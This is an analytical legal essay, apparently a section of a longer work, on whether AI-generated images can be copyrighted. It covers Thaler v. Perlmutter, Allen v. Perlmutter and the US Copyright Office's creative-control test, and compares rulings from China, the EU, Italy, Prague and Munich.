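Thaler also relied on accession, the property rule under which the owner of a cow also owns her calf. He cited a sixth-century Irish king who supposedly extended the rule to manuscripts by declaring that "to every book belongs its copy". Judge Howell had already held that no rule of property could give Thaler a copyright that had never existed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026) added that owning an object is different from owning the copyright in it. Thaler might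 own a print of the picture without any right to stop others from copying it.

Thaler also said that the Office was policing how people make art. Courts protect a photographer's lucky shot, and in 1951 the Second Circuit wrote that a copyist whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accident and claim copyright in it. The Justice Department replied that none of the photography cases named the camera as the author. That answers Thaler's application well, but it would not settle a claim by someone who picked one of four generated images of a heron and adopted it as their own work.

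Thaler argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on that claim. Judge Howell had found that he gave up the argument before the Copyright Office, and his opening brief on appeal disputed her finding in only one sentence.

### The monkey selfie

In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit considered photographs that a crested macaque in Indonesia had taken of itself with the photographer David Slater's camera. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued Slater for infringement on behalf of the macaque, Naruto. The court held that the Constitution did not prevent an animal from suing but that the Copyright Act gave it no right to do so. Like the D.C. Circuit later, the court relied on the Act's references to an author's children, widow and widower, which "all imply humanity".

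*Naruto* decided only who could sue, not whether the photographs had copyright or whether Slater could claim it. The Review Board blurred this distinction when it cited the case to show that a monkey cannot register a copyright. Howell more carefully described it as a ruling on standing, the right to bring a claim. Thaler argued that *Naruto* did not apply to him because he was a human suing over his own property. He was right that it did not settle his case, but its reasoning still counted against him because his claim to own the picture depended on treating a non-human as its author.

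Two other appeals courts' rulings dealt more directly with authorship. In 2011 the Seventh Circuit refused to recognise copyright in a garden whose planting an artist had planned, because the garden owed its form mostly to nature. The court said explicitly that authors must be human. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit had allowed copyright in a book supposedly dictated by celestial beings, because people had chosen the questions and arranged the answers. Both courts looked for human contributions, and Thaler's application showed none.

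### Whether the law should protect machine-made pictures

In his first request for reconsideration, Abbott made a policy case as well as a legal one. He conceded that an AI does not respond to money, but argued that the people who build and own it do, so copyright in its pictures would encourage its development by making it more valuable. Without such protection, he said, a business might have to hire a person for work that a machine could do better, just to get a copyright. He also noted that Britain already protected computer-generated works.

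Howell and Millett both replied that machines need no incentives, which doesn't answer an argument about their owners' incentives. Millett also gave a better reply, that people can still obtain copyright in works they make with AI's help, so they have a reason to develop and use the technology. How strong that reason is depends on how much human contribution the Office demands.

Thaler's own account weakens his prediction that the rule would deter people from using AI. He told the Supreme Court that making AI-generated works had become mainstream since he applied for registration. That change happened while the Copyright Office was refusing to protect such works. Developers can also charge for access to an image generator whether or not anyone owns the copyright in its pictures.

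Thaler's argument about disclosure is harder to dismiss. The Office knew that a machine had made the picture only because he said so. If he had named his company as the author, he argued, he would have received a registration, because the Office has no test for AI-generated pictures and doesn't require a company to identify the human who made a work for hire. The rule therefore rewards applicants who hide the machine's role. The Board answered that applicants who mislead the Office "do so at their peril". In 2023 the Office began telling applicants to disclose AI-generated material, but it still depends largely on their honesty.

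Abbott added that naming the machine would stop people from taking credit for work they had not done, a practice that devalues the achievements of people who create without AI. But the law could require an honest label without also giving the machine's owner a copyright that might last 95 years or more.

Two conservative groups, Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and the Eagle Forum's legal fund, urged the Supreme Court to take the case and rule against copyright protection for AI-generated works. According to IPWatchdog, they warned that large numbers of copyrighted AI works could deter human creators, who would risk large damages for infringing them. A company could generate a million images and accuse illustrators of copying them, and even an illustrator who had never seen the images might need a lawyer to prove it. A group of professors argued for protection, saying it would support the technology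 and help independent creators who use it.

The case for protection would be stronger if people were making too few pictures with AI, but there is little sign of that. The Copyright Office recommended in January 2025 that Congress not change the law. The D.C. Circuit treated the policy dispute as a matter for Congress.

### The Supreme Court's refusal

The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case in May 2025, and none of its judges asked for a vote. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear it, without comment. Bomboy (2026) wrote in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the justices had agreed with the government and the appeals court, but a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits. The D.C. Circuit's decision stands and binds the federal trial court in Washington, though another appeals court could still disagree.

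The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) called the dispute "an easy case making good law", at least as the D.C. Circuit wrote it. Thaler made it easy by disclaiming any traditional human authorship. In its brief opposing review, the U.S. Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that the only question was whether a machine could itself be the author. Between March 2023 and January 2025, the Copyright Office registered hundreds of works that included AI-generated material.

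The D.C. Circuit expressly left open whether the Constitution, which lets Congress grant rights to "Authors", also requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not use its copyright power to protect machine-made works. Otherwise, Congress could protect them by amending the Copyright Act. Millett also left the treatment of far more capable machines, such as the android Data from *Star Trek*, to Congress and the Copyright Office.

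The court did not decide how much a person must contribute to become the author of an AI-generated picture. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection*, Dunning, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that the court also expressed no view on whether the Copyright Office has been applying the right standard. Most people who use image generators claim to have contributed something, as Jason Allen did in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a suit over a picture he made with Midjourney.

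## When is the person who writes the prompts an author?

Jason Allen, an artist in Colorado, entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney in 2022 before he got a picture he wanted to develop. He edited the picture, won a prize with it at the Colorado State Fair and applied to register the copyright. Allen named himself as the author, unlike Stephen Thaler, who had named a machine as the author of his picture. The Copyright Office still refused to register Allen's picture because it concluded that Midjourney had produced most of the image.

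### Creative control

The Office's test is creative control. A person has creative control over a picture to the extent that their choices determine its expression, meaning the particular shapes, positions, light and colours that a viewer can see. Someone may control only part of a picture. For example, a user who draws the outline of a heron controls that outline, but typing "heron" doesn't give a user the same control because the word fits countless outlines.

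Effort, having the idea and choosing among finished results do not amount to control. *Feist* rejected the theory that hard work alone earns a copyright. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, gave the Office the example of a shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance, and finds one in a gallery that specialises in savanna paintings. The painter is the author, even though the shopper had the idea and chose the picture.

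Courts developed these distinctions in disputes between people. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the Supreme Court described the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The same year, the Ninth Circuit held in *S.O.S. v. Payday* that a woman who had told programmers what their software should do was not an author of it. But in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), the Third Circuit accepted that a man could be the author of a map a printer had prepared for him, because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printer only had to carry it out. So a person can be the author of a picture without touching it, as long as whoever follows the instructions has almost nothing left to decide.

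### What the camera cases protect

People who want copyright for prompted images usually compare the generator to a camera. The comparison starts with *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which a lithographic company copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde. The company argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no author. The Supreme Court disagreed because, before taking the picture, Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

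The Supreme Court did not hold that every photograph qualifies for copyright. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), the Tenth Circuit wrote that copyright covers a photograph to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about things like pose, background and lighting. It refused to protect digital models of Toyota's vehicles because their makers had set out to copy the vehicles exactly and added nothing of their own. Tenth Circuit decisions bind the Colorado court hearing Allen's case.

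In practice, photographers rarely fail this test, and Allen can point to how little they have to do to pass it. Judge Learned Hand thought in 1921 that even the simplest photograph shows its maker's personal influence, and courts routinely protect snapshots. The Office can respond that the protection may be narrow. *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013) concerned a photograph of a father carrying his daughter outside a church. The First Circuit held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pair's pose, their clothes, the things they carried or the church against a blue sky.

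### Why the Office thinks prompts are not enough

In its January 2025 report on copyrightability, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give the user enough control to be the author of the output. It limited the conclusion to the technology then generally available.

The U.S. Copyright Office reasoned that prompts are instructions, which convey ideas, and copyright doesn't protect ideas. A prompt may be creative enough to be copyrighted as a piece of writing, but that gives its writer no rights in the picture. Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag had told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make the user an author if the output reflects the user's original conception. The Office accepted that a very detailed prompt could contain the expression the user wants.

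Sarony also gave instructions. He could not arrange Wilde's face by hand, so he had to suggest the expression, and Allen cites a legal scholar's account in which assistants staged the scene and operated the camera. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) replies that the Supreme Court had not considered any work by assistants. A better reply is that Sarony could see the pose and correct it before the exposure, and the camera then recorded what he had approved. That prompts are instructions therefore does little by itself to show whether the person who writes them is an author. *Andrien* shows that instructions can make someone an author when the person receiving them follows them exactly, so authorship depends on what the image generator does with the prompt.

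**The system determines the expression.** To show this, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a professional photo of a "bespectacled cat in a robe reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe". The prompt also asked for fog and stormy weather, highly detailed wood, soft light, a centred composition and a list of photographic effects. Gemini's image included the glasses, robe and pipe, but not the detailed wood. Gemini also supplied the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and facial expression, which the prompt did not mention, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

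The experiment is a fair illustration but weak evidence about the best prompts, because the Office tried only one prompt on one system, and much of that prompt consisted of stock phrases such as "8k" and "sharp focus". A prompt that specified the breed and the position of each paw would have left less for the system to fill in. The government's filing in Allen's case has more examples, all from Midjourney. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl jugs that differed in shape, shade and eyes. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four pictures, in which several bunnies had high ears and one had only one ear. Midjourney warned in its instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, and that the program would randomise anything the user left out.

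A camera also records details that nobody chose, such as every leaf in a landscape. But the photographer chooses the place, the angle and the moment, and those choices fix where each leaf appears. Another camera in the same position would take almost the same picture. The most important difference between a camera and an image generator is that the generator can produce an entirely different composition from the same prompt when the seed changes.

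Users can reduce the variation by fixing the seed, which lets them change one phrase and study its effect. Mondaq's *Dr Thaler Is Right in Part* calls the Office's approach "too blunt" and argues that skilled users who adjust wording, settings and seeds are directing a human creative process. But users cannot know what picture a seed will give until the system has made it, and the seed does not specify where the heron should stand. The Office described seeds in its technical background but did not discuss them when it assessed control.

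The U.S. Copyright Office compared revising a prompt to "re-rolling" dice because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association had argued the opposite, comparing the user to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it looks right. But the painter's earlier dabs stay on the canvas, whereas Midjourney in 2022 started a new picture for each new prompt.

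The dice comparison is also imperfect, because a better prompt changes the odds and rolling again does not. A user who has learned which words the system ignores can get much closer to the intended picture. This takes skill, but many different pictures would still fit the user's description, and the system determines which of them appears.

The Office said that authorship depends on how much the person controls the work, not on whether the result is predictable. A wildlife photographer may leave a camera running, take 600 frames and keep the one in which a fox looks up. The Office would allow a copyright in that frame, mainly because the photographer chose the angle, location, speed and exposure. It reasoned similarly about Jackson Pollock, who could not predict where every drop of paint would land but chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his body. Because it looks for control,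 the Office rejected "authorship by adoption", the theory that a user becomes the author of an unplanned result by accepting it. The law professors Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo had argued that this theory would in effect give adopters rights in ideas, because an adopter who did nothing to make the work has contributed only the idea it matches.

Legal scholar Danny Friedmann argues that the US Copyright Office applies a double standard by expecting AI users to have a fully formed conception and total control, when painters and photographers often have neither. This overstates the Office's rule, under which Jackson Pollock's paintings qualify. But the comparison with snapshots is hard for the Office to explain. A tourist who makes a few quick choices while photographing a cathedral with a phone gets a copyright, while a user who spends a month on prompts gets none. The Office can defend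 that result only by insisting that the tourist's choices fix what appears in the frame. In 2023, a Beijing court accepted that a user's prompts and settings could be enough for authorship.

The report's comparison with commissioned artists is also underdeveloped. The Office said that someone who hires an artist can oversee, direct and understand the artist's work. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI Generated Works* objects that the Office does not clearly explain why an AI user with enough influence over the result cannot also oversee and direct it. The Office's evidence of gaps between prompts and outputs is a reasonable answer for pictures made from text alone, but a weaker one for systems that follow corrections closely.

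The U.S. Copyright Office acknowledged that better tools could change its conclusion and more automation could strengthen it. Some systems already rewrite the user's prompt before making a picture, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3, and the Office thought this gave the user less control over the result. But models released since early 2025 can edit an existing image from plain-English instructions, so a user can ask for a bird's beak to turn left and keep most of the picture. In its 2026 filing, the Office said that Allen's case did not concern those models.

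### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Allen's picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, shows figures in long dresses on an opera stage, in front of a large round window overlooking a bright landscape. In *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) wrote that he started with the idea of women in Victorian dresses wearing space helmets. Midjourney returned four images for each prompt, usually after about a minute. Allen checked which instructions it had followed, then added, removed or reworded instructions and tried again.

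He estimated that this took him 114.4 hours, assuming one minute of generation and ten minutes of review for each of the 624 rounds. He compared himself to a film director giving repeated instructions to a cameraman, and noted that the record for retakes of a scene with dialogue was 148. The comparison doesn't help him much, because directors do much more than ask for retakes, and needing 624 attempts would be good evidence that the director did not control the camera.

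After accepting an image, Allen enlarged it, used Photoshop to fix flaws and add elements, and sharpened it with Gigapixel AI. The government describes these changes as modest and says the figures, poses, composition and lighting stayed nearly identical.

#### The refusals

Allen applied on 21 September 2022, listing himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. The examiner knew about Midjourney from press coverage of the State Fair prize and asked for the prompts. Allen would only describe them in general terms, as covering the subject, genre, tone, colours, composition and how lifelike the picture should be. He said disclosing the exact words could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works.

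The US Copyright Office offered to consider registering Allen's additions if he disclaimed the material that Midjourney had generated. He declined because he wanted to register the whole picture. The Office refused his application in December 2022 and again in June 2023, though the second time it was willing to register his Photoshop changes. Its Review Board issued the final refusal on 5 September 2023. The Board found that Allen's only contribution to the Midjourney image was the text prompt that produced it. It left the Gigapixel changes out of its decision, and said he could file a new application for his edits if he disclaimed the rest.

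Allen sued on 26 September 2024. He complained that others were copying the picture freely, including an Etsy seller and an Australian artist who had put all of it into a new work. The artist had written on Facebook that no theft had occurred because Allen had never owned the rights.

#### The arguments in court

In August 2025 Allen asked the court for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he argued that *Feist* requires only a spark of creativity and that a picture good enough to win an art competition must have one. He cited *Sarony* for the principle that using a machine does not disqualify an author. He also said that artists have always benefited from accidents and that the Office had no authority to "police a creator's methods".

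The Office replied on 16 January 2026 with a motion asking the court to rule in its favour instead. Its objection had always been that most of the picture's creativity was not Allen's, rather than that the picture lacked creativity. This distinction is right, and it defeats much of Allen's argument from *Feist*. The Office also used his list of prompt topics against him, since a genre, a tone and a period are all ideas. He had not claimed that he specified the number of people, the design of the dresses or the position of the lights.

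Allen's complaint about methods is stronger. The Office quoted *Meshwerks* for the rule that courts judge originality by the final product, not the process. Yet the Office needs to know the process to say who made the picture, because the finished image does not show which choices were Allen's and which were Midjourney's. The two positions are consistent if originality and authorship are separate questions, but they mean that two identical pictures can have different legal status depending on whether a person or a machine produced them.

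Allen also accused the Office of inventing a test under which a human must supply the "traditional elements of authorship". The phrase comes from a 1965 report by Abraham Kaminstein, then head of the Office. *Has the Copyright Office Become More Receptive to AI Generated Works* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) found that the Office used the phrase four times in its 2023 guidance but only once in its 2025 report, in a quotation from Kaminstein. The Office told the court that the phrase restates settled law. Its case doesn't depend on the phrase, because the decisions about commissioned works lead to much the same result.

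Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting Allen on 3 September 2025, as Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* notes. Lee had told the Copyright Office in 2023 that a prompt of one or two words was unlikely to be enough for authorship, so his support doesn't depend on treating every prompter as an author.

Allen refused to disclose his prompts, so the judge cannot compare them with the picture. This makes the case a poor test of whether a detailed prompt can be enough to make someone an author. Allen probably can't submit the prompts now, for the same reason that Thaler couldn't change his account in court.

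The two sides also disagree about how freely the judge may reconsider the refusal. Allen relies on *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. The Office agrees that judges decide what "author" means, but says that it merely applied a settled meaning to the facts and that judges should overturn such findings only if they are unreasonable. This disagreement could decide the case, because the finding that Midjourney determined the expression is partly factual.

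Judge William Martínez could also rule narrowly. Allen asked to register everything in the picture, so the Office wins if more than a trivial part of it is not his work. The judge would not have to decide whether the prompts gave Allen a claim to some smaller part. Allen's motion asserts that "at least some" of the work reflects his creative decisions, which is a better argument for a limited registration than for the one he wanted. Even if Allen wins, the Office says, the court could only order it to reconsider the application, not to register the picture.

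The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling had appeared by early December. No American court has yet decided whether prompts can make someone the author of an image.

### Arranging, restyling and editing

By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI. Those registrations cover only what a person contributed, and a few well-known applications show how the Office separates that contribution from the rest.

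*Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book by the artist Kris Kashtanova, who wrote the text and made the pictures with Midjourney. The Office registered it in 2022 without knowing about Midjourney, then reopened the matter. Kashtanova described a process of trial and error with "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. In February 2023 the Office replaced the registration with a narrower one that covered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the pictures and words, but not the individual pictures. Kashtanova had retouched a character's lips in one picture. The Office found this change too minor to qualify for copyright, but said that more substantial edits could qualify.

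This follows an old rule about compilations. A person who selects and arranges material creatively can own the arrangement without owning the material, as the editor of an anthology of public-domain poems does. Kashtanova decided which picture went in each panel, what order they came in and which words went with them, and readers can see those decisions in the book. Allen also made selections, but he ended up with a single image, so he arranged nothing. He conceded in his motion that selecting one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

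Kashtanova then took a different approach with *Rose Enigma*, giving the system a prompt and a hand-drawn picture of a masked face with flowers. The output kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems and leaves, while the system added realistic skin, depth and shadows. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the drawing's expression that remained visible in the output and excluded the additions. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes this treatment of a user's own artwork as a new refinement of the Office's position. It fits *Sarony* well, because Kashtanova fixed the expression in the drawing before the system generated the image, much as Sarony arranged Wilde's pose before taking the photograph.

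The similar case of *Suryast* had a different result. Ankit Sahni, an Indian lawyer, photographed a sunset and used an app called RAGHAV to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. He chose the photograph, the painting and the strength of the effect. In December 2023, the Review Board upheld the refusal to register the image because the app had determined how to combine the two pictures. The Board treated the image as an adaptation of the photograph and asked who had created the new material. Sahni's photograph can still have its own copyright. The main difference from *Rose Enigma* is that Kashtanova disclaimed the system's additions, whereas Sahni claimed the restyling. If he had claimed only the visible parts of his photograph, the reasoning in *Rose Enigma* might well have supported him.

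Users can also control an image by editing one region at a time. In an example from the Office's report, a Midjourney user generates a lithograph of a meadow trail, draws around part of it, and asks for a stream there instead. The Office said that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let users control the selection and placement of individual elements. Whether the result is creative enough for copyright depends on the case.

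The Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture of a woman with spaghetti-like hair and a slice of melted cheese, the day after it published the report. Kent Keirsey, the head of the software company Invoke, had generated a base image and then made about 35 changes to selected regions. The Office refused at first but agreed after he sent a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material, but not the cheese or the hair as separate images. His position is much like that of someone who makes a collage from scraps that anyone may use.

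ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) objects that this kind of editing cannot be separated from repeated prompting. The objection is partly right, because inside the region Keirsey marked, the system still produced the details and he could only accept them or try again. But he decided where each new element went and what stayed unchanged around it, and these decisions accumulated in one picture. Allen's record contains no comparable decisions. According to the Office, he could only accept or reject each image as a whole.

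### From a single prompt to repainting

The table applies the Office's approach to the heron in the yellow raincoat. Courts have not yet tested most of these results.

| What the user does | What copyright protects | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Types one prompt and keeps the first picture | Nothing in the picture; perhaps the prompt, as text | The system determined how the heron looks |
| Revises the prompt 600 times and picks one picture | Nothing in the picture, though Allen disputes this | Effort and choice do not determine the expression |
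| Enlarges the picture and removes a few blemishes | Usually nothing | The changes are too minor to be creative |
| Applies a Van Gogh filter to their own heron photograph | The original photograph, but not the restyling | The app determined the new brushwork, as in *Suryast* |
| Uploads their own drawing and has the system render it | Whatever remains visible of the drawing | The user fixed those lines first, as in *Rose Enigma* |
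| Puts twenty generated herons into a comic with their own words | The words and the arrangement, but not each heron | The user made those choices, as in *Zarya of the Dawn* |
| Replaces the bus stop, the bag and the sky region by region | The arrangement, if it is creative enough | The user placed the elements, as in *A Single Piece of American Cheese* |
| Repaints the bird and the puddle by hand over the output | The new painting, but not the generated parts that remain | The user determined the new expression directly |
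| Uses the output only for inspiration and paints a new picture | The whole painting, apart from anything copied from the output | The user created the expression |

Protection does not always get broader further down the table. Someone who repaints only the beak owns the copyright in only the new beak, while the creator of the comic may own the copyright in the arrangement of a whole book. If more than a trivial amount of generated material remains, the applicant must disclaim it, which narrows what the registration covers.

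Editing by conversation doesn't fit neatly into any row. Suppose a user asks a current model to turn the heron's head, move the bench to the left and lower the street lamp, and the model makes only those changes. The user has typed only prompts, yet has placed individual elements much as Keirsey did with his marked regions. The Office's reasons for protecting his arrangement seem to apply here too, provided the user can show which changes they asked for and that the model made them. A user who wants to claim the result would be wise to keep the prompts and intermediate versions.

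## Authorship of AI images outside the United States

The US Copyright Office asks who determined the expression in a picture. Other countries define a work differently, so a picture that a user refined with prompts, such as the night-bus heron, could have a human author in one country and none in another. Chinese courts look for a person's intellectual input. Courts in the European Union look for free and creative choices that show the author's personality. Britain gives copyright to some pictures with no human author, and Ukraine gives such pictures a separate, shorter right.

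### *Li v. Liu*

On 24 February 2023, Li Yunkai used Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic picture of a young woman at dusk. Li posted it on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, with the tag "AI illustration". A few days later, Liu Yuanchun used it to illustrate a poem on another platform, without the watermark that Xiaohongshu adds to downloaded pictures. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

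The Beijing Internet Court's judgment in *Li v. Liu* (2023) describes how Li made the picture. Li downloaded a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to Asian faces and an add-on model that adjusted its style. Li then prompted it for a highly realistic colour photograph of a "japan idol" with dreamy black eyes and reddish-brown plaits, outdoors at golden hour, with film grain. A much longer negative prompt listed things to avoid, such as cartoons, bad hands and watermarks. Li wrote only the first few of those terms and copied the rest from a forum.

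Li set the program to 33 rounds of noise removal, a height of 768 pixels, a guidance scale of 9 (how closely the picture follows the prompt) and a seed of 2692150200. Li got from the first picture to the final one by reducing the add-on's influence to 0.75, lowering the seed by one, and then adding words to the prompt, including "shy", "cool pose" and an instruction to look at the camera.

Chinese law defines a work as an original intellectual achievement in literature, art or science that can take some form of expression. The court found intellectual input in how Li chose and ordered the prompts, chose the settings and selected the result. It acknowledged that the model had "drawn" nearly all the lines and colours, but held that Li had designed the figure through the prompts and the layout through the settings, and that the revisions showed Li's own aesthetic judgement.

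At the hearing, Li changed individual words and settings and got different pictures. The court inferred that different people would produce different results with the same model, and that the picture was therefore not merely mechanical. The US Copyright Office also relies on variation, but as evidence that users lack control. Li's demonstration proves that the input affected the picture, but not that it determined the woman's face. Lowering the seed by one was hardly an artistic choice, since its effect is unpredictable. The settings also affected the layout less than the court suggested, since the number of rounds and the guidance scale do not specify where anything should go.

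A commissioned painter is normally the author of a picture, even when the client gives detailed instructions. The court rejected the comparison because an AI model, unlike a painter, has no will of its own. In its view, the user was creating with a tool, much as people do with smartphone cameras. This reasoning rules out the model as the author, but it doesn't establish that the user is, because a picture can have no author. The court's policy argument supports its conclusion more strongly. The court thought that copyright should encourage people to create with the newest tools, including people who cannot draw.

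The court awarded Li the statutory minimum of 500 yuan, about $70, and ordered Liu to keep an apology online for at least 24 hours. Liu had offered evidence that one seller was asking 9.9 yuan for more than 12,000 AI pictures of women, but the court was not satisfied that they were comparable to Li's. It also said that Li had a duty to tell the public about the use of AI and had fulfilled it with the tag.

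### Later Chinese rulings

A court in Changshu also protected an AI picture, an image of half a heart that its maker had refined in Midjourney and Photoshop. Then in March 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, in the same province, refused protection for three pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025), a designer had posted the pictures with her Midjourney prompt, hoping to attract a manufacturer. Negotiations with one company failed, and the defendants used her prompt to generate similar designs, modified them and sold the chairs. She asked for 200,000 yuan and lost at trial and on appeal.

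The designer could not reproduce the chairs in Midjourney with almost the same prompts. The court took this as a sign that the pictures did not express her own choices, and said that users must document how they refined the prompts and adjusted the settings. Reproducibility is an odd test of authorship, though, because a user who saves the seed and settings of an open model can regenerate a picture that took no thought, and a watercolourist can never repeat a wash exactly. A greater weakness in the designer's case was that she claimed copyright in the first output of a short prompt and had not changed it afterwards.

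The Beijing Internet Court itself took a stricter line on evidence in a case it announced in September 2025, after an appeal court had upheld its ruling. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, a creator named Zhou sued a company over a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant. Zhou had not kept the original prompts or generation records and tried to recreate the picture during the lawsuit. The court found that Zhou had only used the software to describe the finished picture, which did not prove how it was made. Li had also reconstructed the process afterwards, but had used the original settings and reproduced the disputed picture.

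In November 2025, a court in Shanghai's Huangpu district rejected a claim to copyright in AI image prompts. The claimant had written six sets of Midjourney prompts for images of jellyfish, koi, mushrooms and other subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha, as if drawn on papyrus. It argued that the prompts were literary works, like screenplays, and that the defendants had copied them. China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) reports that the court found only unordered lists of common artistic terms, which expressed ideas, and said that ownership of short keyword prompts could restrict ordinary language. The claimant also failed to prove that the defendants controlled the Midjourney account that had used the prompts. The Shanghai High People's Court included the ruling in a list of typical cases, according to City News Service's *Shanghai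 Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*. Together with *Li v. Liu*, the ruling means that a user in China may own copyright in an image but not in the prompt that produced it, whereas a user in the United States is more likely to own copyright in the prompt than in the image.

Chinese courts still protect some AI-made works. A court in Guangzhou gave two people suspended prison sentences for recording and reselling more than 1,700 AI-made short dramas. Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying* notes that the dramas' makers had supplied original scripts and plot outlines as well as prompts, so their contribution was much easier to identify than Li's.

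Lawyers disagree about whether the law has changed. Technology's Legal Edge describes one principle applied to different facts, while Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes a shift from accepting basic selection and direction to demanding verifiable records. Both can be right, because the definition of a work is the same as it was in 2023, but a claimant now needs better evidence that an image meets it.

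In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on disputes involving AI, but it did not address whether AI output can be a work. In commentary on the guidance, quoted in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026), the judges wrote that scholars and courts are far from a consensus. *Li v. Liu* therefore remains a trial court's decision that other Chinese courts need not follow.

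### The European originality test

The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a work to be "the author's own intellectual creation". It has developed this test since 2009, and national courts in all member states must apply it. An object meets the test if it reflects its author's personality by expressing free and creative choices. If technical considerations, rules or other constraints left no room for such choices, the object does not qualify as a work.

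In *Painer* (2011), the court applied the test to a school portrait. A portrait photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting before the shot, the framing and angle when taking it, and the developing method afterwards, so even a fairly plain portrait can qualify for copyright. This resembles the American reasoning in *Sarony* and leaves the same difficulty for prompts, because the choices have to be visible in the picture. A user who makes many choices about wording may still have made few about how the picture looks.

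Italy's highest court commented on the authorship of software-generated images in January 2023 but did not rule on it. The public broadcaster RAI had used a picture of a flower by the architect Chiara Biancheri in the set for the 2016 Sanremo song festival. The lower courts found that RAI had infringed her copyright. RAI then argued that software had generated the flower, a fractal, and that Biancheri had merely chosen an algorithm and approved the result. The court refused to consider this argument because RAI had raised it too late. But it added that using software does not rule out creativity, and that a judge would need to examine how far the software had taken over the artist's creative work.

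*RAI v. Biancheri* is often cited as an AI case, though it concerned a fractal program, which is much simpler than a text-to-image model and is not trained on pictures. The case is useful because it leaves the trial judge to decide a question of degree. The Italian parliament adopted a similar position in September 2025, when it amended the copyright statute to cover works that people create with the help of AI, as long as they result from the author's own intellectual work.

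The Municipal Court in Prague gave the first known European ruling on an image generated from a prompt on 11 October 2023. The claimant had asked DALL·E for an image of two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a Prague law office, showing only their hands. A law firm copied the image to its website. The claimant said that he was the author because the AI had followed his specific instructions. His only evidence was his own statement, and the court held that he had not proved his claim. It also held that the image was not a work, because no natural person had created it, and that the prompt was at most a theme or an idea, which Czech law does not protect.

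That combination makes the Prague ruling narrower than its reputation suggests. The prompt specified a subject, a setting and one restriction on the framing, and left the details of the hands, table, light and pen to the model. A claimant with detailed instructions and a record of corrections would have given the court a harder case to decide.

Such a case reached the Munich Local Court in February 2026. AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026) concerns three logos that a man had generated for his website and an acquaintance had copied. The two had argued about whether copyright could protect AI images, and the judge suspected that they had gone to court partly out of academic interest. The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who checks the stone after every blow and corrects it.

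The court accepted that prompting can produce a work, including when the user intervenes step by step. However, the creative elements in the prompts must dominate the output so strongly that the whole object counts as the user's own original creation. None of the logos met this standard:

- **A laptop with a law book floating in front of the screen.** The prompt was a two-line request for a "simple but unusual" logo for a site where people could read statutes. The court found no creative decision in it.
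- **An envelope in front of a building with columns.** The claimant had written and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters. Much of it asked for qualities such as "modern, minimal, and distinctly original", and it let the model choose between waves, rays and concentric circles. The court likened it to a written brief for a human designer.
- **A handshake with a ringing bell.** The claimant chose one of four proposals and then asked for a series of changes, including different skin colours for the two hands. Some of the requests corrected the model's mistakes, and others, such as "make the bell look more artistic", left the artistic decision to it.

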